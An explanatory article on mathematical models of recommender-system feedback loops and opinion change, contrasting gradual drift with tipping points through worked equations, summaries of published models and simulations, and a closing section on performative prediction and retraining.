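# Gradual drift and tipping points in models of recommender systems and opinion change

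## What is the difference between drifting and tipping in a feedback loop?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses what each user of a platform sees and learns from how the user responds. Shops, music services, video sites and news feeds use them. Opinion dynamics uses mathematical models to study how people's opinions change through contact with other people and with content. The two subjects overlap when a recommender's choices change the opinions it learns from.

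In some models of this feedback loop, opinions drift, meaning that they change continuously and the size or speed of the change varies smoothly with the strength of personalization or another parameter. In others, opinions tip, meaning that they change little until some quantity passes a critical value. Beyond that value, the population may polarize (divide into two well-separated opinion groups) or radicalize (move toward the extremes on one or both sides). In some of these models, the population stays polarized or radicalized even after the cause is removed. A small correction to a platform therefore brings a small improvement where opinions drift, but may have no effect or a large one where they tip.

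### The loop, step by step

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, built a model small enough to follow by hand. One user reads a news aggregator about one issue. The user's opinion is a number between −1 and +1, and every article takes one of two positions, −1 or +1. A round goes like this:

1. The aggregator shows an article.
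2. The user clicks or does not. The chance of a click is one half plus half the product of opinion and position, so a user at 0.2 clicks on 60% of positive articles and 40% of negative ones.
3. The aggregator updates its records: how many articles of each position it has shown, and how many clicks they drew.
4. The user's opinion moves to a weighted average of three numbers, namely the opinion the user began with, the opinion the user holds now, and the position of the article.
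5. The aggregator picks the next article. Usually it takes the position with the higher share of clicks so far. With a small fixed probability it takes the other one.

The next article therefore depends on the click record and the user, both of which have just changed. The occasional contrary pick in step 5 is called exploration, which means showing some items at random, or because little is known about them, rather than because they are predicted to do best. The weight on the starting opinion in step 4 is called anchoring.

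Suppose the three weights in step 4 are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A user whose opinion starts at 0.2 and who sees a positive article moves to 0.28, and the chance of a click on the next positive article rises from 60% to 64%. If positive articles keep coming, the opinion levels off at 0.6, where the pull of the starting opinion cancels the push of the articles.

A headline is enough to move the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks. Rossi and colleagues chose this so that the user would absorb all news alike. Any slant that the opinion picks up must then come from a slant in what the aggregator shows.

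Real recommenders learn from millions of people and retrain on batches of data. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feedback loop at that scale. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. The paper also points out that outsiders can observe little of this, because the usual datasets record what users chose but not what the platform had recommended beforehand or how often it retrained. This is a large part of why research on the subject relies so heavily on models.

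### Gain, damping and fixed points

Loop gain is the size of a deviation after one trip around the feedback loop, divided by its size before. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a sound system that feeds its output back into its input. A disturbance fades if the gain is below 1, but if the gain is above 1, it grows into a squeal that lasts until someone intervenes.

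A feedback loop with a gain below 1 can still amplify a push a lot. At a gain of 0.9, a lasting push of one unit comes back as 0.9, then as 0.81, and so on, and these contributions and the original push add up to ten units. At a gain of 0.5, the total is two units. The total rises smoothly with the gain. This is the simplest form of drift, in which the loop amplifies a push but the total effect stays finite.

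Damping is whatever pulls the state back toward its resting point, such as forgetting or anchoring. More damping means a lower loop gain.

A fixed point is a state that a model stays in once it gets there. It is stable if small deviations die out, as with a ball at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they grow, as with a ball balanced on a hilltop. The opinion of 0.6 in the example above is a stable fixed point as long as the articles stay positive.

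A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points as a parameter passes a critical value. In a pitchfork bifurcation, a neutral state loses stability and two opposite states appear. In the common form, these states grow continuously out of the neutral one, so a plot of the fixed points looks like a fork. In a fold bifurcation, a stable and an unstable state appear or vanish together. When they vanish, a system that was resting in the stable state moves to a remaining stable state, which may be far away. Folds often come in pairs, and the pair produces hysteresis, meaning that the system tips at one parameter value and returns only at another. Moving the parameter back just past the tipping point therefore doesn't return the system to its earlier state.

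### One equation that does both

All of this fits into one line:

$$\dot{x} = -d\,x + g\,\tanh(x) + b$$

Here $x$ is an opinion, where zero is neutral and the sign shows the side, and $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change. Damping is $d$, and reinforcement, $g$, is how strongly the loop pushes an opinion further in the direction it already leans. The function tanh rises in step with $x$ while $x$ is small, then flattens out at 1. This suits a feed, which cannot be more than entirely one-sided. The last term, $b$, is an outside push that does not depend on the opinion, such as a news event or an editorial slant. The scale is arbitrary, and $x$ may exceed 1, unlike the news reader's opinion.

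The equation is a one-person version of a model that Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) built for groups in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*. They started from the classical assumption that people average the opinions around them, interpreted the negative term as a person's resistance to changing opinion, and then let the influence of others saturate. Applying their equation to a recommender requires the further simplification that the feed depends only on the user's present opinion, as if the recommender learned instantly. The aggregator of Rossi and colleagues counts every click since the beginning, so it lags behind the user's present opinion.

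With no outside push, the rate of change near neutral is about $(g - d)\,x$, because tanh(x) is almost equal to x there, and the loop gain is $g/d$. If damping is 1 and reinforcement is 0.9, any leaning shrinks back to zero. With reinforcement at 1.1, a small leaning grows until tanh flattens enough for damping to balance reinforcement, and the opinion settles at a size of about 0.55. At 1.5, it settles at about 1.29. In both cases, the opinion stays on the side of neutral where it started.

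The change at $g = d$ is a pitchfork bifurcation, where the resting opinion changes steeply but without a jump. With reinforcement at 1.01, one per cent past the threshold, the resting opinion is 0.17 in size. If reinforcement rises slowly enough, the opinion moves continuously away from zero, and it returns along the same path when reinforcement is lowered again. Abrams and colleagues draw a parallel with physics, where second-order transitions happen at the same parameter value in both directions, while first-order transitions show hysteresis. For example, water can stay liquid below 0 °C, but ice melts at exactly 0 °C.

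In another type of pitchfork, the system jumps instead of changing gradually. This can happen when reinforcement depends on the opinion. *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making* (2024) describes a decision-maker whose attention increases as its opinion moves further from neutral. The strength of this extra feedback determines which type of pitchfork occurs.

The threshold has the same structure for a network of people. In *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks*, Xing, Bizyaeva and Johansson (2026) give the critical level of attention to others as damping divided by the sum of two terms. The first is the weight each person puts on their own opinion, and the second is the weight on other people's opinions multiplied by a measure of how densely the network connects them, so denser contact lowers the threshold. When people influence one another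 positively, everybody leaves neutral on the same side just past the threshold, and the two prongs of the pitchfork are the two sides on which they could agree. In the model of Bizyaeva and colleagues, opposed camps branch off from neutral when people push away from each other's opinions. A pitchfork therefore describes polarization only if $x$ measures the distance between camps. If $x$ is the leaning of a whole population, the pitchfork describes the population moving to one side together.

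Strictly, the fork also requires perfect balance. If the equation includes a small constant push of 0.1, raising reinforcement from 0.9 through 1.0 to 1.1 moves the resting opinion from 0.55 to 0.71 to 0.87, with no visible change at the old threshold. The opposite opinion becomes available only at a fold, when reinforcement reaches about 1.30. *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (2026) shows that, for a single decision-maker, any bias breaks the fork into one continuous branch and a separate fold. Few real audiences are perfectly balanced, so in most of them crossing the threshold would look like smooth movement toward the favored side, while a second resting opinion would become possible on the other side without being noticed.

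That second resting place is what makes jumps possible. Hold reinforcement at 1.5 and vary only the outside push, slowly, first downward from 0.3 and then back up from −0.3. The opinion comes to rest here:

| Outside push $b$ | Resting opinion, push falling | Resting opinion, push rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | −1.10 |
| 0 | 1.29 | −1.29 |
| −0.1 | 1.10 | −1.44 |
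| −0.2 | 0.77 | −1.58 |
| −0.3 | −1.70 | −1.70 |

As the push decreases, the opinion stays clearly positive down to a push of −0.2, and just beyond that it drops to about −1.59. The drop comes where the pull of damping and the response of reinforcement change equally fast with $x$. For these values, that happens at $x \approx 0.66$, which gives a critical push of about −0.21. By symmetry, the opinion jumps back up only when the push reaches about +0.21. Between those two values the resting opinion depends on history, so bringing the push back to zero after the drop leaves the opinion at −1.29. Bizyaeva and colleagues describe this as a form of memory, in which only a large change of input will switch an opinion once it has formed.

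So the same system can change continuously in one parameter and abruptly in another. The level of reinforcement determines whether the push can cause a jump. At 0.9, no push causes one, because damping is stronger than reinforcement at every opinion. Lowering reinforcement can also reverse a change that removing the push does not. An opinion at −1.29 returns to neutral when reinforcement is lowered to 0.9 with no push, so no counter-push is needed.

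Folds also occur in models with an explicit recommender. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) modeled a platform that broadcasts one recommendation to everybody, where people discount views far from their own. They proved that a recommendation above a critical value creates a second stable consensus, farther from the platform's target, where the audience can get stuck.

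### Three things that "sudden" can mean

People call a change sudden if it is fast, discontinuous in a parameter, or hard to reverse. These properties are independent, and researchers have never agreed on which of them a tipping point must have. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, define a tipping point generically as a small change in parameters that leads to a significant change in a system's properties, and note that writers often add abruptness and irreversibility. van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, prefer to keep the old, loose metaphor, in which runaway change beyond a threshold carries a system to a new state. Abrams and colleagues are stricter, requiring self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and they classify anything that lacks one of these as an important transition.

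Under the strict definition, the jump at a push of −0.21 counts as tipping, but the pitchfork at $g = 1$ does not, because the opinion returns when reinforcement falls. Under the loose definition, both count. The label matters little, but a claim that a platform "tipped" is hard to assess without knowing which of the three properties its author means.

Speed is the property that most often misleads people about whether a system is drifting or tipping. Just above the threshold, a leaning grows in proportion to its size. Its time constant, the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, is $1/(g - d)$, where $g$ is reinforcement and $d$ is damping. With damping at 1, the time constant is 2 units at a reinforcement of 1.5, 10 units at 1.1, and 100 units at 1.01. An opinion that starts from a leaning of 0.01 reaches half its final size after about 9 units at a reinforcement of 1.5 and about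 230 units at 1.01. If a unit were a week, those times would be about two months and more than four years, so a system just past its tipping point would look like it was drifting to anyone who watched for only a few months.

A system can also tip slowly. With reinforcement at 1.5 and a push of −0.2, the opinion can rest at 0.77. If the push then moves to −0.21 and stays there, the positive resting state no longer exists, but the opinion takes nearly 70 units of time to reach neutral because it moves slowly through the region where that state used to be. If the push moves to −0.25 instead, the opinion reaches neutral in about 10. In ecology, Hastings and colleagues observe that change near a tipping point can be slow, so relatively quick action may still rescue a system that has in effect already tipped, as others have argued for coral reefs. Abrams and colleagues make a similar point about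 ice sheets, whose collapse over millennia is abrupt compared with the time they took to form.

The shape of the movement can distinguish drifting from tipping. Below the threshold, an opinion that answers a new constant push moves fastest at the start and then slows down, whereas above the threshold, a small leaning moves slowly at the start and then speeds up. In *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021) applied a general model of opinion dynamics to political elites in the United States and looked for this kind of acceleration. They found that polarization speeds up as self-reinforcement approaches a critical threshold, and concluded that Republicans appear to have crossed it while Democrats were approaching it. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because an outside push that kept growing would also produce an accelerating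 curve, even without a threshold.

A model's output can change in one direction over time and in the opposite direction as a parameter increases. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using real purchase and listening records. Each simulated user took an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender retrained at regular intervals. Comparing the ends of runs suggested that higher adoption made individual consumption more diverse. Within each run, however, individual diversity fell over time, for every recommender tested. This decline is drift, and comparing only the ends of runs would have missed it. The adoption rate mainly set the level from which the decline began.

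A single shock can also cause a jump, without any slow change in a parameter. With reinforcement at 1.5 and no push, a shock has to move a user's opinion by 1.29 to carry it across neutral and into the other camp. Under a push of −0.2, the resting opinion is 0.77 and the boundary between the camps is 0.54, so a shock of 0.23 is enough. The push weakens the opinion by less than half but reduces the shock needed to overturn it by more than four fifths. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping through a bifurcation, tipping through noise, and tipping that occurs because a parameter changes too quickly for the system to keep up. The one-variable equation is too simple to show the third kind as long as the push stays between its two critical values. Models in which the recommender and the user adjust at different speeds are more likely to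 allow it.

### The main families of opinion model

The numbers above depend on one rule for how opinion responds to content. Other modelers use different rules, which *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sorts by mechanism.

- In averaging models, each person moves toward a weighted mean of the opinions around them.
- In bounded-confidence models, people also average, but they ignore any opinion that lies too far from their own.
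- In voter models, opinions are labels such as yes and no, and a person simply copies a contact.
- In reinforcement models, a message on one side of an issue moves a person further toward that side, whatever the person already thinks.

Each rule fixes the loop gain even without a recommender. In plain averaging, the pull of the group and the resistance of the individual cancel exactly once everybody agrees ($g = d$ in the equation, with no saturation), so a shared opinion neither grows nor fades. Bizyaeva and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because an arbitrarily small nonlinear term will generally destroy the behavior that a linear model predicts. Bounded confidence can leave a population in several clusters, but nobody ends up more extreme than the most extreme person at the start.

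Starnini and colleagues compare reinforcement with moving toward a message and moving away from one, and find that only reinforcement makes people more extreme when they hear their own opinion repeated back to them. This matters a lot for recommenders because a well-tuned feed does roughly the same thing. If two users see only content that matches their present opinions, the one who averages stays put, while the one who responds by reinforcement becomes more extreme. In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) argue that predictions about personalization depend on assumptions about how people respond to messages, along with others about who talks to whom. They also argue that both the alarmed and the reassuring sides of the public debate have made claims that go beyond the evidence on these assumptions.

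## When does a single user's taste drift without any threshold?

In the one-line equation above, a leaning grows only if reinforcement exceeds damping. Some models of a single user have no damping, so any positive reinforcement eventually moves the user's interests away from where they started, and the design of the recommender affects only how fast this happens.

### Interests that grow with exposure

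Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when taste drifts in a model of one user and a set of items. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as cookery. The user's interest in an item is a number with no upper or lower limit, positive for liking and negative for dislike. It changes only when the recommender shows the item, by an amount that depends on the current interest and on chance. They use "echo chamber" to mean the reinforcement of an interest by repeated exposure, whether or not other people are involved, and "filter bubble" to mean the narrowing of what the recommender shows.

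A user's interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from their starting values eventually exceeds any given bound, even if they return toward those values in between. They are strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity, so that they eventually stay beyond any given distance from the start.

For weak degeneracy, their theorem requires a dividing level of interest. At or above this level, each showing must have some chance of raising the interest, and at or below it, some chance of lowering it. These chances must also vary continuously with the interest. If the recommender keeps showing the item forever, weak degeneracy follows with probability 1. Strong degeneracy needs two further conditions. No single showing may move the interest by more than a fixed amount, and the average change must stay above some positive amount when the interest is high enough and below some negative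 amount when it is low enough. The interest then goes to plus or minus infinity.

Weak degeneracy is very easy to satisfy. Suppose that each showing halves the interest and adds a random shock drawn from a bell curve. The halving damps the interest heavily, but the theorem still applies, because a large enough shock will eventually carry the interest past any bound before it falls back. Only strong degeneracy describes lasting drift, and its most important condition is that the push does not fade.

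In the linear case, the arithmetic is simple:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the interest after $t$ showings, $b$ is a constant push, and $k$ is the net reinforcement per showing. The loop gain is $1+k$. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at $-b/k$. If $k$ is positive, the interest grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly $-b/k$. With $b = 0$ and $k = 0.01$, an interest of 1 grows to 2.7 after 100 showings and about 145 after 500. With $k = -0.01$, it shrinks to 0.37 after 100.

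So this model does have a threshold, at $k = 0$. It is easy to overlook because $k$ is a net figure, and assuming that it is positive already places the user beyond the threshold. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics of users' interests are usually unknown. They assume the worrying case for some items and ask what a designer can do about it.

### What the recommender's design changes

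They answered with a simulation. The stock has 100 items, and the recommender shows five at each step. The user clicks on each with a probability that rises with interest, from 50% at an interest of 0 to 88% at an interest of 2. A click raises the interest by the item's own step size, and no click lowers it by the same amount. Step sizes are random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, averaged 30 runs, and found this order of speed, fastest first:

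1. The "optimal oracle" knows every item's step size and shows the five items with the largest.
2. The "oracle" knows the user's present interests exactly and shows the top five.
3. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, ranks items by their click rate so far plus a bonus for items it has rarely shown. It tries every new item first.
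5. The random recommender picks any five.

With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. The paper's appendix shows that the distance from the starting interests eventually grows in proportion to time for all five recommenders. According to the appendix's formulas, with the simulation's settings, this distance grows about seven times as fast under the optimal oracle as under random choice.

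If an item's step size is negative, a click lowers the interest and a missing click raises it, so the interest is pulled back toward zero. Interest therefore goes to infinity only for items with positive step sizes, about half the stock, and not for every item, as Jiang and colleagues write. Leaving out the self-correcting items makes the optimal oracle about ten times as fast as random choice. The oracle never needs them, since it picks the items that reinforce interest most strongly.

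A little exploration, added as noise in the ranking, made taste drift faster under the oracle. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items that the user happened to like best at the start, and these may reinforce slowly. Some noise gives other items a chance to be shown, and those that reinforce quickly then climb to the top and stay there. Once there was some noise, adding more steadily slowed the drift because it spread the recommendations over more items.

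A growing stock of items can stop the drift altogether, but only if the recommender shows the new items. A recommender that runs forever must show at least one item infinitely often unless its stock keeps growing, and growth at least in proportion to time lets it limit how often it shows each item. In simulations of 10,000 steps, taste stopped drifting under random choice even when the stock grew only with the square root of time, from 100 items to 600. It nearly stopped under UCB too, with a slight upward tilt. It stopped under Thompson sampling only when the stock grew in proportion to time, to about 50,000 items, and it kept drifting under both oracles at every growth rate tested.

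### When liking one item means liking similar ones

This remedy depends on the items being independent. If a user is interested in cookery as a category, adding a thousand new cookery videos does not weaken that interest. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected that independence contradicts how most recommenders work, since they infer from one item how a user will respond to similar ones.

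The modeled recommender uses matrix factorization, which describes each item and each user by a short list of numbers called features. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, which it converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. Items with higher scores are more likely to be shown. After each response, the system adjusts the user's features to reduce its prediction error.

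The user in this model is always slightly ahead of the prediction. If the score is positive, the true chance of liking the item is a little higher than predicted, and if it is negative, a little lower. The gap is the product of three factors: the user's sensitivity, a scaling factor that keeps the chance between 0 and 1, and a drift function,

$$r(z) = 2.33\,z\,e^{-z^2}$$

where $z$ is the score. The function peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then falls off, since people with firm opinions change little. For example, at a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of liking. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the true chance is 79%. The system notices the extra likes and raises the score, and the user moves ahead again.

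The proof that this never settles is short. The expected change in the user's features is a sum over all items, in which each item's features are weighted by the item's chance of being shown and by the gap between the true and the predicted chance of liking it. Because the gap always has the same sign as the score, the update takes the form

$$u_{t+1} = (I + M_t)\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the list of the user's features, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M_t$ is a matrix that stretches every list of features it acts on, provided that the items vary in all features. The list $u_t$ therefore gets longer at every step. The only fixed point is zero, a user with no preferences, and it is unstable at any positive sensitivity. Adding items to the stock does not affect the argument.

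In simulations with artificial items and with real film and song ratings, the user's features grew in every case, and faster for more sensitive users. Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated a stock with a rare type of problematic content. Even when it made up only 0.1% of the stock, a user with an initial taste for it received more and more of it, because ordinary items that resembled it led the user to it.

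With no stable fixed point, the score never settles, but its growth soon becomes very slow because the drift function falls off so fast. For example, a system might show a single item with one feature equal to 1 at every step to a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, and apply each correction in full. A score that starts at 0.3 then reaches 2 after about 55 steps. It takes about 7,800 more steps to reach 3, and about 12 million more to reach 4. The predicted chance of liking the item is 88% at a score of 2 and 98% at 4. After the first hundred steps, an observer would hardly see any movement. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of divergence as an open question.

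A more serious weakness is that the model defines the user's true taste relative to the system's estimate. If an engineer reset the estimate to zero, the user would immediately like everything equally. Real people's tastes do not depend on what a platform has recorded about them.

### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They looked for users for whom a classifier rated more than 25% of the videos shown over a week as likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For the treatment group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Each group had 37,000 users, and the experiment lasted three weeks. Both groups saw about the same amount of this content at first, but the treatment group then saw progressively less. Its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

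This shows that a platform can reduce a user's exposure to one kind of content without losing engagement, at least for three weeks. We can't tell from it whether anyone's taste drifted, because the experiment measured impressions and interactions, and cutting scores by 90% reduces impressions whether or not tastes change. The gap widened gradually, which would fit a feedback loop, but the loop could run entirely through the recommender's records, with fewer views leading to fewer recommendations. To test for a change in taste, researchers would have to offer both groups the same choice of videos afterwards and compare what they picked.

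### Does the drift need unlimited interests?

Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also hold for interests confined to an interval, if degeneracy then means coming arbitrarily close to an end of it. The drift therefore doesn't depend on interests growing without limit, which no real interest does. It matters less in the bounded case, however. On the scale of their simulation, raising a click rate from 99% to 99.9% takes as large a change of interest as raising it from 50% to 91%, but hardly anyone would notice the first increase.

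Other models limit interests from the outset by representing a preference as a direction, which can turn but cannot grow. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) studied such a user with a fixed stock of items. They found that a recommender can easily keep the user satisfied, but that the user's preference may end up at the nearest available item. They call this "mode collapse" and note that it need not involve polarization. They propose instead to reward the recommender for keeping the preference where it started. Always showing the item closest to the original preference doesn't keep it there unless the match is exact, because the preference moves to the item and stays. Alternating at random between items on different sides of the preference can do better.

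Preferences can also converge when the content adapts. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models each user and creator as a direction. At each step, the recommender shows every user one creator. Users turn toward creators they like and away from those they dislike, and creators turn toward users who like them and away from those who don't. Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has at least some fixed chance of being shown to every user, then from almost any starting point all users and creators end up arbitrarily close to one direction or its exact opposite. The proof also assumes that users adapt at a limited speed and creators more slowly still, but the same thing happened in simulations without these limits.

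In the theorem, "polarization" includes the case in which everybody ends up on the same side. The theorem also doesn't specify how long polarization takes. It holds because some sequence of recommendations leads to the final state and every sequence has some chance of occurring. For the paper's standard simulation, with 50 creators and 100 users, the proof's lower bound on the chance of the right recommendations in a single step is about 1 in $10^{257}$. The evidence that polarization happens within a reasonable time comes from the simulations, where it appeared in nearly all runs within 1,000 steps.

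Exploration increases polarization in this model. If every creator reaches every kind of user, all creators respond to much the same audience and shift in the same direction. Showing each user only the most relevant creators allows separate niches to survive. Lin and colleagues measured polarization by how closely creators line up along a single axis, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. The value was 1.00 when users could see all 50 creators, 0.50 when they could see only their top ten, and 0.27 when they could see only the best match. But narrowing the selection also reduced the variety of content reaching each user almost to zero.

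Variety for one user and variety across a platform can therefore move in opposite directions. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, reported that for Amazon purchases the loop made individual shopping more diverse but concentrated overall demand on a few popular items. Their 2026 paper, discussed above, qualifies the finding about individual shopping, since individual diversity fell over time within each run.

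### Forgetting brings the threshold back

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item stays the same until the recommender shows that item again. Allowing the user to forget changes the conclusion far more than limiting the scale of interest does.

In their simulation, one showing changes the interest $\mu$ by $\delta\tanh(\mu/2)$ on average, where $\delta$ is the item's step size. This is the saturating reinforcement of the one-line equation, without any damping. Suppose that the user also loses a small fraction $f$ of every interest at each step, and that the recommender shows the item in a share $s$ of all steps. The average change per step is then

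$$s\,\delta\,\tanh(\mu/2) - f\,\mu$$

and the loop gain near zero is $s\delta/(2f)$. Take a step size of 0.01 and forgetting of 0.2% per step. If the recommender shows the item at every step, the gain is 2.5, and a positive interest settles at about 4.9, where the user clicks 99% of the time. If it shows the item in one step out of twenty, as random choice did in the simulation, the gain is 0.125 and the interest fades to zero. The threshold lies at 40% of steps. With even this much forgetting, the design of the recommender decides whether an interest takes off at all, and not merely how fast it does.

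The same happens in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues if a penalty pulls the features back toward zero. Engineers often add such a penalty to matrix factorization, but this model leaves it out. In the one-item example above, a penalty that removes 10% of the score at each step makes the neutral state stable for users with a sensitivity below about 0.09. A user with a sensitivity of 0.5 settles at a score of about 1.05, or a predicted 74% chance of liking the item. Kalimeris and colleagues point out that general results on when a retrained system settles down do not cover this case, because matrix factorization violates the assumptions of those results.

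Where a user's interests can settle, the recommender also influences where they do. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) describes a user whose profile settles at a mixture of the items consumed. In one example, the recommender can choose between two harmless items, one of which scores 1% higher at the start but resembles a harmful item. A recommender that compares only current scores shows the higher-scoring item, which pulls the settled profile toward the harmful one, whereas showing the other item would pull it away.

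### Users who remember where they started

Anchoring limits drift in a different way, by tying the opinion to its own starting point rather than to zero. The news reader of Rossi and colleagues is anchored, and the average opinion in their model settles at one of two values:

$$x^{\pm} = \frac{a\,x_0 \pm c\,(1 - 2\epsilon)}{a + c}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting opinion, $a$ is the weight on it, $c$ is the weight on each article, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the aggregator shows the position with the lower click rate. The plus sign applies if positive articles come to dominate, and the minus sign if negative ones do. If $a = c = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a user who starts at 0.2 ends at either 0.55 or −0.35, depending largely on luck with the early clicks. If the aggregator chose articles at random, the same user would end at 0.1.

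How far the opinion moves depends smoothly on the weights and the amount of exploration, so this is drift, but with a limit. Even without the anchoring, the opinion would end at 0.9 or −0.9 wherever it started, because a user who averages never becomes more extreme than the articles.

Which side the user ends up on does involve a threshold. Both outcomes are possible only if the absolute value of the starting opinion is less than $(c/a)(1-2\epsilon)$. For the user who starts at 0.2, the negative outcome disappears once the chance of a contrary article exceeds 40%. If the starting opinion has twice the weight of the articles and the chance of a contrary article is 5%, any user who starts beyond 0.45 in either direction stays on the same side. Simulations by Rossi and colleagues matched these limits closely.

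Exploration reliably reduces the distortion here, but it also reduces clicks. With equal weights, raising the chance of a contrary article from 5% to 15% reduces the shift caused by personalization by 22%, from 0.45 to 0.35. For a user who starts at neutral, it also cuts the aggregator's advantage in click rate over random choice by 40%, from about 20 percentage points to 12. A platform that measures its success in clicks therefore has a reason to explore less than is good for its users' opinions.

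*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) extends this to 500 anchored users of a video feed. The users like, dislike or ignore each video, and a video influences them more the longer they watch. The recommender scores each video by the user's past likes and watch time and by the video's current popularity among all users. Davidson and Ye ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting and measured polarization as the spread of opinions around their average.

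When opinions started out mostly neutral, polarization increased as the recommender concentrated more on the highest-scoring content, rising by 34% at the strongest concentration, but when the population was already divided, polarization fell slightly. When content covered only two extreme positions, both populations became highly polarized. Adding a third, neutral position reversed this, because neutral content went viral and drew everyone toward it. With eleven or more positions, most users found something close to their own opinion and changed little.

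The weight on popularity produced the most abrupt change. Polarization rose at weights below one half and fell sharply above that, which Davidson and Ye liken to a phase transition. They varied the weight in steps of 0.1, too coarse to distinguish a true threshold from a steep but smooth change. The drop also depends on the viral content being neutral, as it usually was in their runs. Extreme viral content would pull everyone toward its position.

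Davidson and Ye's supplement contains the most direct test of anchoring. In the main simulations, a user's starting opinion has a weight of only 10% in each update, so a user who watches half of every video ends up with an opinion that is 82% content and 18% starting point. Davidson and Ye repeated everything with a weight of 80% on the starting opinion, which reduces the share of content to 11%. They describe the results as similar, but the effect reversed for the initially neutral population, where polarization now fell at every level of sharpness they tried.

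## When does a system retrained on its own effects settle down?

The models of a single user describe how a person's interests change within the feedback loop. The loop also runs through successive versions of the recommender, each trained on data that the previous one influenced. The theory of performative prediction is about whether this sequence of versions converges. Its main theorem gives a threshold for the loop gain below which the system can drift but cannot tip.

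### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. The theory began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate when its model rates an applicant as risky, making default more likely. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example for recommenders. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, since a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers and so makes light traffic less likely.

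The theory represents a model by its parameters, $\theta$. The distribution map, $\mathcal{D}$, gives the distribution of data that appears once a model is in use. The map's sensitivity is the most that this distribution can change per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

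Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\text{loss}(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is judged on the data it produces itself. By definition, the optimum never has a higher loss than a stable point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the optimum is much harder to recognize. A platform can check for stability by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes, but to check for optimality it would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

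### One number, three sensitivities

Suppose that a system predicts a single number, such as the average time users spend on a certain type of video. The mean of the data is a constant $c$ plus the sensitivity $s$ times the last prediction. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the mean, so retraining gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = c + s\,\theta_t$$

The fixed point is $c/(1-s)$, and each round multiplies the distance from it by $s$. Here the sensitivity is the loop gain. With a constant of 1 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions develop like this:

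| Sensitivity | Fixed point | Prediction after 5 rounds | After 100 rounds | Rounds to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.52 | 19.9 | 14 |
| 1.05 | −20 | 5.53 | 2,610 | never; it doubles in about 14 |

After five rounds, the predictions at 0.95 and 1.05 still look similar, although those at 0.95 are approaching a limit and those at 1.05 are diverging.

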